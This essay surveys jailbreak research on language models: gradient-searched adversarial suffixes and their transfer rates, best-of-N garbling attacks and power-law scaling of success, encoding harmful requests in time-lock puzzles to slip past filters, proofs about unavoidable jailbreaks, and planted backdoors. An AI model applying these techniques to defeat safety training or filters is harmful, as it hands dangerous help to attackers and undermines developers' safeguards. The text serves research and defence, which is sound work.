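### Searching with gradients

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which describes an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks. Earlier automated searches had mostly failed against chatbots with safety training. The new algorithm leaves the harmful request unchanged and looks for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to the end of the request. The suffixes usually look like gibberish.

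The algorithm needs a number to improve, and Zou and colleagues chose the probability that the model begins its reply with a few words that agree to the request and repeat it. This exploits a weakness described in *Jailbroken*, that a model which has begun to comply tends to continue. The opening has to repeat the request because otherwise the search might find a suffix that merely changes the subject to something the model would help with.

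If x is the request, s the suffix and y the desired opening, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the search tries to minimize the loss

L(s) = −log p(y | x, s) = −[log p(y₁ | x, s) + log p(y₂ | x, s, y₁) + …]

A loss of 2.3 means the model has a 10% chance of producing exactly that opening, and a loss of 0.1 means about 90%.

The search is difficult because text is discrete. Someone attacking an image classifier can make each pixel slightly darker or lighter, and a gradient, which measures how the loss responds to tiny changes, shows which way to go. But there is nothing halfway between two tokens. The open models in the study, whose weights anyone could download, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. There are 640,000 options even for changing a single token of an existing suffix.

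The algorithm therefore uses the gradient only to make a shortlist:

1. It calculates the gradient at each of the 20 positions, which gives a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement token would lower the loss.
2. It shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position, or 5,120 replacements in all.
3. It picks 512 of these at random and runs the model on each to find the true loss.
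4. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and starts again, 500 times over.

The third step is necessary because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The whole run tests about 256,000 suffixes, a very small fraction of those possible. Small details of the search made a big difference. An older method called AutoPrompt was nearly identical, but at each step it chose in advance which one position to change. When the task was to make the small open model Vicuna-7B produce an exact harmful string, AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and the new method 88%.

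Zou and colleagues searched for a universal suffix by adding up the losses for 25 requests, bringing in each new request once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. A single suffix found this way worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B and 84% of those to Meta's Llama-2 7B.

Calculating gradients requires access to a model's weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models like GPT-4. Zou and colleagues ran the search on several open models at once and tried the resulting suffixes on closed ones. They counted a request as answered if any of a handful of suffixes worked.

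| Closed model (2023) | Harmful answers to plain requests | With the suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The suffixes may have worked well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Whatever the reason, an attacker could jailbreak some closed models without inside knowledge of them.

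These suffixes do much worse against later models. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, allowed 15 tries at each of 100 harmful requests. Suffixes from the 2023 method succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5, 15% to GPT-4o and 2% to Claude Sonnet 4. Repeating the request without a suffix succeeded on 56%, 7% and 5%, so the suffixes gave no advantage against Sonnet 4. A related method reached 44% on Sonnet 4, but it combines a suffix found by search with a long template that people wrote.

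*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports similar results for prompt injections. Suffixes found using a small Qwen model worked about a fifth to a third of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models tested were not the strongest of late 2026.

Bigger open models also resist the method better, even when the attacker has their weights. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that success fell as models grew, and *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) found negligible success on a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters.

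The 2023 suffixes mostly no longer work against leading chatbots, but similar suffixes may exist for the newer models. Older search programs had failed on the same kinds of model that the 2023 method then broke, and *Claudini* (2026) reports that search algorithms designed by Claude have since reached a much lower average loss on open models.

### What each searcher optimizes and how much it learns

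Each of these searches selects for something that usually accompanies a successful jailbreak, rather than directly for harm. The searches also differ in how much information they get from a failed attempt.

| Search | What it selects for | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A person using a chatbot | A reply that the person judges good enough | The full reply, including any objection |
| A jailbreak-sharing site | Users' votes | Whether other people got the prompt to work |
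| A gradient search on an open model | The probability of an agreeable opening | The exact loss, plus an estimate for every one-token change |
| Suffixes carried over to a closed model | Success on the open models | The closed model's reply, which the gradient search never uses |
| A program that rewrites prompts | A score from an automated judge | The reply and the score |

The gradient search gets by far the most feedback, but Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. A small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour sharply in ways the gradient doesn't predict. But a program that is told only whether each attempt succeeded can't build on near misses, they write, and is more or less searching at random. So their own program, which used a language model to write the variations, received comments on each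 attempt as well as a score.

People still did better than the program. On a selected set of prompt-injection tasks, the program succeeded on 69%, while the human contestants together succeeded on all of them. The comparison favored the people, since more than 500 had entered for $20,000 in prizes. But they had less precise feedback than a gradient gives, and they made up for it by proposing better attempts. People know what a story or an official notice is for, so they can guess which one will make a request look legitimate.

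*Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of good proposals replacing detailed feedback. The researchers had GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, write fluent endings for harmful requests and checked whether any of them worked. On average across six models, the gradient method took about 15 minutes to find one ending, which succeeded on 86% of requests. A single ending from GPT-2 succeeded on 33%. With 100 endings, which GPT-2 generated in a few seconds, at least one worked on 79% of requests.

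Attackers also run into Goodhart's law. When Zou and colleagues ran their search against four open models, the loss fell or levelled off throughout, but success on closed models rose only for the first half of the run and then declined, because the suffixes had begun to fit quirks of the open models. An agreeable opening is also an imperfect measure, because a model can agree and then say nothing harmful. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports much higher success rates when replies were judged by their openings than when GPT-4o judged their content. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking program learned to repeat a string many times because this raised its score, even though it showed nothing about the defence.

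A search for a suffix that jailbreaks one request can find a suffix that also works on others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes 1,200 suffixes found by gradient search on a small Gemma model. Each search targeted a single request, yet most of the suffixes also worked on at least 2% of the requests tested. A suffix that works on 2% of requests is far from universal, but an attacker who collects many suffixes can pick out the strongest.

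### Why closing one route leaves others open

OpenAI's ChatGPT update of 6 November 2023 stopped many of the jailbreaks people had been sharing. About 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues had collected now worked less than 10% of the time. The most effective prompts still worked 48% of the time. When the researchers changed 1% of the words in these prompts, the success rate rose to 52%. Changing 5% raised it to 78%, and changing 10% raised it to 86%. Making small changes to a prompt to get past a safeguard closely resembles searching for the nearest unblocked strategy.

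Developers can block a whole family of attacks and still leave others open. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play jailbreak in *Jailbroken*, and even refused a harmless request presented as role-play. But an attacker who could choose among 28 methods could still get harmful answers to all 32 test requests. In Luo and Han's tests three years later, the old prompts that gave the model a persona worked at most 1% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, less often than asking plainly. Disguising the request as part of another task had a success rate of 98% on GPT-4o and 60% on Sonnet 4. This method got 36 tries per request and the persona prompts only five, but even with 36 tries, the plain request reached only 8% on GPT-4o and 6% on Sonnet 4.

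One explanation is that different jailbreaks exploit different properties of the model. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) built a set of 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 methods to 300 harmful requests, and tried them on five small open models. They trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed, using the model's internal activity before it wrote anything. When tested only on methods included in their training data, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and more than 80% of the time for three of the models.

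The researchers then trained the probes without one method and tested them on it, repeating this for each of the ten most successful methods. Average accuracy was now usually below 70%, and on some methods the probes did worse than random guessing. Unless this was due to chance, the signs that predicted success for other attacks predicted failure for these. The exception was a Mistral model with no safety training, where the probes did consistently better on unfamiliar attacks.

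A developer who learns to recognize today's attacks therefore can't assume that the same signs will reveal tomorrow's. Kirch and colleagues add that the attacks could share a feature that their probes couldn't detect. Role confusion may be one such feature for some attacks. Ye and colleagues found it behind both fake reasoning and fake user commands hidden in web pages, so a fix that made models respect the tags might stop many attacks at once. They think current models instead memorize what known attacks look like, which does little against new ones.

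*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares the search for jailbreaks to the search for zero-day exploits, which are attacks that the defenders have never seen. Its main example is memory errors, which account for about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities. Languages such as C let a faulty program write outside the memory set aside for its data, and an attacker can use this to take control. Decades of patches and defences have not ended these attacks. The lasting remedies are to prove the code correct, which is very laborious, or to use a language that rules out the error.

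The comparison fits jailbreaks in two ways. A chatbot, like a program with a memory error, has no firm boundary between data and the instructions it follows. Attacks also take much less effort than defences, since anyone can write a new prompt but retraining a model takes substantial work.

A good software patch removes a flaw, and the programmer can check that it has gone, but safety training only makes a harmful answer less likely. As the reworded ChatGPT prompts showed, an old attack may work again after a few changes. However, a company that runs its own chatbot can update it for everyone at once, while users of ordinary software often put off installing patches. The closest equivalent to a safer programming language would be a model that could reliably identify the source of each piece of text. That would stop attacks that rely on fake reasoning or fake system messages, but an attacker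 could still encode a request or disguise it as another task.

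## Is there a proof that every model can be jailbroken?

Developers have closed many routes to a jailbreak, and attackers have kept finding others. Several papers try to prove that some route will always stay open, but none proves this for every model. "Every model can be jailbroken" can mean that a jailbreak exists, that someone can find it with feasible effort, or that it produces something harmful. The proofs deal almost entirely with whether a jailbreak exists.

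### A model as a mixture of behaviours

A language model learns from text by all sorts of writers, some polite and some vicious. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone types a prompt. Safety training makes α small.

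A prompt changes the weights in the way that evidence changes the odds between two suspects:

odds of the bad source = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

Suppose α is one in a million, and an attacker writes a sentence that is 1,000 times more likely to come from the bad source than from the good one. The odds that the text comes from the bad source rise to about one in 1,000. A second such sentence makes the odds about even, and a third makes them about 1,000 to one in favour. The model then writes almost exactly as the bad source would.

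The theorem needs two assumptions about the bad source. Each further sentence drawn from it must, on average, add more than some fixed amount β to the logarithm of the ratio P₋/P₊, however long the text already is. The bad source must also stay bad after any prompt. Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and assume that the bad source's average score never rises above some negative number γ. For any small margin ε, there is then a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

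(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Since α appears inside a logarithm, making the bad source rarer helps very little. With ε = 0.1 and β = 5, which is at the low end of the paper's estimates, four sentences are enough when α is one in a million, and seven are enough when it is one in a trillion. Having the model write 1,000 answers and showing only the best-behaved one adds between one and two sentences. In a conversation, the attacker has to write more because each refusal counts as evidence for the good source.

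Wolf and colleagues tried this on a chat version of Llama 2. They couldn't extract a bad source from a real model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and prompted the original with the copy's sentences. The original became disagreeable too after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. They also estimated that β was five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before safety training. From this, they conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

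### A common misreading

The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour with a finite probability, "within the limits of this framework". Readers tend to forget this qualification. In a 2026 online discussion, one commenter cited the paper as solid mathematical proof that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will raise that chance as close to certainty as the attacker likes. The commenter later reread the paper and retracted the claim.

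The theorem guarantees that an attacker can make the model about as bad as its bad source. If 60% of that source's sentences score −1 and the rest score +1, its average score is −0.2, and the attacker is guaranteed bad sentences about 60% of the time. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, so a model that wrote one bad sentence and then corrected itself would still count as jailbroken.

The theorem's assumptions matter more than this. Anyone can write any model as a mixture of two sources using arithmetic alone, but the theorem also assumes that one source stays bad after every possible prompt, which is a much stronger claim. If safety training taught a model to recover even in contexts that strongly suggest bad behaviour, the model might contain no such source, and the theorem would not apply to it.

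### Counting the possible answers

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It divides a prompt into a concept (what the request is about) and a query (the wording around it). The attacker may change only the query. For each harmful concept there are n possible answers, some harmful and some safe, and the model gives each a probability. A prompt counts as a jailbreak if the total probability of the harmful answers reaches a very small threshold. The threshold can be small because an attacker can ask repeatedly. At 1%, about 100 tries should produce one harmful answer.

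Suppose rewording the query can shift the model's probabilities by a distance ε towards the harmful answers. The theorem, which the paper labels "Jailbreak is unavoidable", puts the chance that a jailbreak exists at no less than

1 − c × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x, and a is larger when more of the possible answers are harmful. The number c (γₛ in the paper) measures how heavily safety training has concentrated models in the region the attacker can't reach. The chance is over the models that training might have produced, not over the attacker's attempts.

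With about a million possible answers, a = 0 and a shift of only 0.003, Φ is 0.9987. If c is 1, a jailbreak exists in at least 99.9% of cases. If c is 100, the guarantee falls to about 87%, and it disappears when c is above roughly 740. So under the theorem, jailbreaks are unavoidable unless safety training has worked very well, and whether it has is the point in dispute.

Su and colleagues also assume that safety training never removes harmful answers from the list of possible ones, and that the attacker can achieve the shift ε. They don't say how much effort that would take. They used their analysis to design a modified form of RLHF, which cut the average success rate of one set of attacks from 42% to 37%.

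### Hiding a request from a filter

Developers also put filters around their models. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, proved that there are models that no fast outside filter can protect, assuming that a certain kind of cryptographic puzzle is as hard as cryptographers believe. The result depends on who has how much computing power:

| Party | Computing power | Access |
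|---|---|---|
| Attacker | About what it takes to generate an innocent prompt | No secret shared with the model |
| Model | Enough to solve the puzzle | The prompt |
| Prompt filter | Much less than the model | The prompt, and practice queries to the model, but not its weights |
| Output filter | Can exceed the model's, but not what it takes to judge the eventual harm | The prompt and the answer |

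The puzzle is a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can solve, but only by working through a set number of steps. Its maker multiplies two primes, p and q, to get N. The solver starts with a given number and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by N. As far as anyone knows, a solver who has only N must do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help.

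The maker has a shortcut. Knowing p and q, the maker can replace the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If p = 3, q = 11 and N = 33, squaring five times from 2, and keeping only the remainder after division by 33 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The maker can instead divide 2⁵ = 32 by 2 × 10 = 20, which leaves 12, and then divide 2¹² = 4,096 by 33, which again leaves 4. With a billion squarings and very large primes, the shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

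In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the solution to a puzzle unlocks it, then disguises the puzzle and the encrypted request as random digits. The attacker generates an innocent-looking prompt with a language model, using these digits in place of the random numbers that normally help choose each word. The target model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't tell this prompt from an innocent one.

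The target model does this because the researchers designed it to. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, concedes that the model's behaviour may be contrived. The 2026 version argues that an outside body's filter would have to work on every model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a good reply to anyone promising a universal filter, but it doesn't show that the filters around any particular chatbot must fail. *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) overlooks this distinction when it concludes that "there's always going to be a way to break through".

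The result for output filters is limited to answers whose harm becomes apparent only after a lot of further computation or once someone acts on them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize.

Their experiments suggest that weak filters are a problem in practice too. Of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, 34% got past a small filter from Meta. When the researchers encoded the prompts in ways that a larger model could decode, up to 88% got past it. But the theorem doesn't cover filters as powerful as the model, filters that read the model's internal activity, or safety training.

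### A rewriting theorem and an argument from Gödel

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) consider a defence that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. They give a computer-checked proof that no such rewriter can simultaneously give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every output safe.

To see why, imagine prompts on a line from 0 to 1, where a prompt's position is its risk and anything below 0.5 is safe. The rewriter leaves safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Since it can't make sudden jumps, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and 0.5 isn't safe. This result covers only prompts exactly on the boundary, but under further conditions, including that risk rises steeply enough there, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe. The theorem doesn't apply to a filter that blocks suspicious prompts, because such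 a filter does make sudden jumps. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude safety training and output filters.

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a much broader claim. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that for any fixed set of guardrails, some prompt will evade them. The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that no fixed, consistent set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. NIST announced the result in a news release in June 2026.

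The proof doesn't support this conclusion. It shows that the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n" is unprovable, where x is a forbidden prompt. That statement is about how far the text of the prompt can be compressed, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about its compressibility. Vassilev's argument would apply equally to a filter that blocked everything, which would be useless but which no jailbreak would get past.

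NIST advises developers to keep looking for weaknesses and fixing them until finding a new one takes more resources than attackers have. This advice is sensible with or without the proof.

### Existence and cost

Anything protected by a secret key has an input that always defeats the protection, the key itself. A 128-bit key is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and trying them all at a trillion a second would take around 10¹⁹ years. Nobody thinks encryption is hopeless because the key exists. Another participant in the 2026 discussion made this point against the commenter and added that what matters is making the input harder to find.

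Inputs that fool a machine learning model can likewise exist but be impractical to find. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a task in which each input carries a digital signature and the classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. Slightly altered inputs that fool this classifier exist, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could find them by trying every signature. An attacker with realistic computing power could not, unless the signature scheme is breakable. The paper leaves open whether this can work for practical tasks such as recognizing images.

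Another example is *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), which describes how a dishonest developer could build a classifier with a secret key. The developer can use the key to get any output by slightly altering any input. Nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the tampered model differs from the original.

Seeing a model's weights doesn't always help either. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) studied networks whose first layer is a fixed set of random numbers that compresses the input. Even without tampering, these networks have pairs of different inputs that produce almost identical outputs. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, no efficient algorithm can find such a pair, even with all the weights. The networks must also meet strict mathematical conditions,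 so the result doesn't carry over to chatbots.

Nobody has shown that a chatbot's jailbreaks are hidden this well, and ChatGPT's first users found several in a day. But people learned by trying, not from a theorem, that jailbreaks are easy to find. Wolf and colleagues come closest to a claim about how hard the search is, since their prompts are short and easy to generate for anyone who has the bad source. Attackers don't have it, and the experiment used a stand-in made by retraining a copy of the target model, which outsiders ordinarily can't do with a closed model.

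Where their assumptions hold, the existence theorems establish the first premise of the security-mindset argument, that the system fails on some inputs. They don't establish the argument's claim about search, which needs evidence of how hard jailbreaks are to find, because an existence proof applies equally to a model that takes a minute to break and one that takes a thousand years.

Even a proof that a jailbreak-proof model exists wouldn't mean that a developer could train one. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) proved that for some tasks a robust classifier exists, and there is enough data to identify it, but no efficient algorithm of a broad class can learn it.

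None of the proofs measures whether a jailbreak gives an attacker anything useful. Wolf and colleagues made a chatbot disagreeable, and Su and colleagues label each possible answer either harmful or safe. A harmful answer might still be wrong or too vague to use. If a model doesn't know how to make a weapon and can't work it out, no prompt will get working instructions from it.

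## Does jailbreaking succeed more often the harder attackers search?

The existence proofs don't establish how much work it takes to find a jailbreak. Researchers have measured this by letting attackers try repeatedly, and success rises with the number of tries. Part of this rise would happen with any imperfect safeguard, because more tries give an attacker more chances to succeed.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

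Suppose each try at a forbidden request has a chance p of drawing a harmful answer, whatever happened on earlier tries. One try fails with chance 1 − p, and N tries all fail with chance (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Requests differ in difficulty. Suppose p is 1% for half of them and 0.01% for the other half, for an average of about 0.5%.

| Tries per request | Easier half broken | Harder half broken | All requests broken | If p were 0.505% for every request |
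|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 32% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

A model that looks safe in a single test can therefore fail on most requests under sustained attack. But when p varies across requests, some requests survive many more tries than they would if every request had the same average p, because after a few hundred tries almost all the unbroken requests are hard ones.

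With a smoother spread of difficulty, the curve can look like a power law. After N tries, the unbroken requests are mostly those with p below about 1/N, so the later part of the curve depends on how many very hard requests there are. If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average of (1 − p)ᴺ is exactly 1/(N + 1). About one request in 11 is unbroken after 10 tries, one in 101 after 100, and one in 1,001 after 1,000. Ten times as many tries leave about a tenth as many unbroken requests, which is the constant ratio that makes the curve a power law.

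More generally, let p be the chance that a single try breaks a given request. If the share of requests with p below some small x is proportional to x^α, the share still unbroken after N tries falls roughly as N^(−α). When α is 0.4, making ten times as many tries leaves about 40% of the unbroken requests still unbroken. This power law appears only in the average over requests of different difficulty, not in any single request.

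All this assumes that the tries differ. Sending the same prompt 10,000 times to a model that always gives the same reply counts as only one try. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the variation has to come from randomness in the prompt, the model or the defence.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), the garbling study that Armstrong and colleagues later copied, tested a very simple search. A program sent the model up to 10,000 randomly garbled versions of each of 159 harmful requests, stopping once it got a harmful answer. Failed attempts had no effect on how later versions were garbled. GPT-4o judged the answers, and people checked every answer it flagged. An answer counted as harmful if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

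Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words. That rose to 41% with 100 randomly garbled versions of each request and 78% with 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0% on a single plain request to 50% after 10,000 garbled ones. On GPT-4o, 100 tries cost $9 and drew harmful answers to half the requests. Similar random changes to images and recorded speech also worked. All of these models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the products of late 2026.

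Most of the successful prompts did not reliably get past the safeguards. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again, the prompts drew a harmful answer only about 30% of the time. They also found no pattern in which garblings worked on which requests. Still, with 500 tries, garbling drew harmful answers to 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating the plain request did, depending on the model. Their explanation is that garbling makes the model's behaviour more variable, which gives a rare harmful answer more chances to appear.

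The order in which requests broke was similar for most pairs of models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Some requests are therefore harder than others whichever model receives them, as the arithmetic of a power law requires. The success rates did fit the formula

−log(success rate) = aN^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each model. When the success rate is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to the unbroken share, so this is the same power law as before. Using only the first 1,000 tries, the researchers forecast success at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. They tended to forecast too low for the models that broke most often.

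### The dispute over the curve's shape

Three papers from 2026 disagree about whether the power law is real. The answer matters to a developer who can run only 100 tries per request but wants to predict how often jailbreaks would succeed with 10,000.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) defend it in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. One of its two parameters, α, controls how many requests have a p close to zero. The unbroken share then falls as N^(−α) once N is large, as in the argument above.

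They tested this with three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted success at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Using each request's observed success rate as its p was simpler but was off by 12.04 points, because a request that failed all 100 times gets a p of zero and is therefore predicted never to succeed.

Feng and colleagues also found that the attack that works best on one try may not be the best over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random garbling did worse than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes on a single try, but did better by 15 tries.

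Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found a power law only for weaker attacks. When they added a suffix found by gradient search to requests sent to small open models, the unbroken share fell much faster, roughly as

N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

μ is zero if some requests are almost perfectly safe. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of a harmful answer, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. For example, if p is at least 1% for every request, at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, or about 0.004%, can go 1,000 tries without a harmful answer. On their account, a strong attack removes the nearly safe requests, while a weak one leaves some. Attacks on a stronger GPT model still followed a power law.

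Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, rejects both the fixed power law and the explanation of the crossover. Biroli's model has two barriers to a harmful answer, one belonging to the request and one that changes with each garbling. Its five fitted parameters are the average height and spread of each barrier and the correlation between them. In this model the logarithm of p is roughly normally distributed across requests, so there are fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution implies. The exponent therefore rises as the search goes on. In Biroli's data it rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries. Making ten times as many tries would leave 79% of the unbroken requests unbroken at an exponent of 0.1, but only 1% at an exponent of 2.

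Biroli fitted the model to five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and tested long forecasts on two of them, both Qwen models. Forecasts that used 100 tries to predict the unbroken share after up to 10,000 tries were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta method. Most of these experiments added random noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker can't do to a closed model. However, a check with garbled text gave the same general structure.

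According to Biroli, the exponential crossover may come from testing too few requests. In any finite list, the hardest request eventually becomes the only one likely to be unbroken. The curve then shows the chance of that request remaining unbroken, which falls exponentially. When Biroli took random subsets of the 400 requests, the crossover came later for larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

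That is good evidence about Biroli's own data. It doesn't settle what happened in Halder and colleagues' experiments, because their crossover appeared when they used suffixes from a gradient search, an attack that Biroli's model doesn't cover. The two explanations predict the same curve when the list of requests is short, so repeating the suffix experiment with lists of different lengths would help tell them apart.

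The dispute is mainly about the hardest requests. In all three accounts, success keeps rising, and none provides a way to distinguish a very hard request from an impossible one. Under stricter judging, as many as 43 of Biroli's 400 requests never succeeded. The fitted curves are based on the assumption that these requests would eventually succeed.

### What counts as a success

Every point on these curves depends on how a judge, usually another program, scores the answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three open models, with 50 harmful requests each, and scored the results in three ways. One attack translated the request into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, scored this attack as successful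 in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%). A language model that also judged whether the answer was specific and convincing scored it as successful in four (2.7%).

Much of the gap comes from answers that neither refused nor helped. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. The attack ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and last under the stricter judge.

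The number of tries can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In the original set-up, an attack that rewrote the request could collect up to 25 answers, while one that used a science-fiction story got only one answer. The rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points. When the researchers allowed both attacks at most five answers and limited the rewriting attack to a single line of search, it trailed by 50 points.

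The judge's errors matter more as the search gets longer. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. By the same formula as before, 10,000 tries per request would appear to break 63% of requests. This is a form of the optimizer's curse, because searching for answers the judge calls harmful also turns up the judge's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 2 answer each unchanged request 100 times. Keyword matching gave a success rate of 100% and the stricter judge gave 50%, though some of the answers were incoherent or irrelevant to the request.

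Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by having people review the flagged answers. Biroli ran two automated judges on the same answers; the first flagged 4.4% and the second 0.3%. A blind manual check found that only 14% of the answers flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the second. A curve based on the first judge therefore mostly shows how quickly a model triggers false alarms. Biroli's forecasts also held up with the stricter second judge, so the finding about the curve's shape is more reliable than any particular success rate.

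### Attackers' compute and defenders' compute

Counting tries is a poor way to compare attacks, because one step of a gradient search may run the target model more than a hundred times. Some researchers therefore count the arithmetic operations an attack needs. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) did this for four kinds of attack in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*. Success rose with compute and then levelled off, and attacks that reworded prompts were more successful than attacks based on numerical optimization for the same amount of compute.

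*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the compute needed to jailbreak a model on half of a set of requests. Gradient search needed 20 times as much compute against a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion. An attack that picked at random from eight well-known tricks, such as role-play and encoding, needed only 2.8 times as much. The twentyfold figure overstates the larger model's resistance, because most of the extra compute went to running a bigger model rather than to taking more steps. The larger model was about 15 times the size, so each step of the gradient search took roughly 15 times as much compute.

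Safety training had mixed effects in tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues. An attacker that rewrote its prompts succeeded on 75% of requests against a small Qwen model with extra safety training, down from 98% against the ordinary version. But the success rate of gradient search was higher against the model with extra training, at 67% compared with 36%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the extra training used natural-language attacks and so didn't prepare the model for the strings of gibberish that gradient search produces. They allowed each attack only 10 steps and tested only small open models.

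Defenders can also use compute for adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that fool a model and train the model on them. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared the compute needed for this with the compute needed to attack. Most of the models tested were classifiers for tasks such as recognizing spam, so a successful attack usually meant a wrong label rather than a harmful answer. In a spam task, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could still succeed 2% of the time by less than doubling its own compute.

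The attacker had this advantage at every model size in the study, but it shrank as the models grew. If the trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more resources than defending it. But the study tested spam filters, so applying this result to chatbots is a long extrapolation.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the same data to estimate how much adversarial training is needed to bring attack success down to 10%. The compute needed grew as the 0.60 power of model size, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much compute for adversarial training, and ten times as much for pretraining. Adversarial training took about 0.3% of the pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. This favours the defender, but every model faced an attack with the same number of steps.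 The result doesn't show who would have the advantage if attackers also used more compute against larger models.

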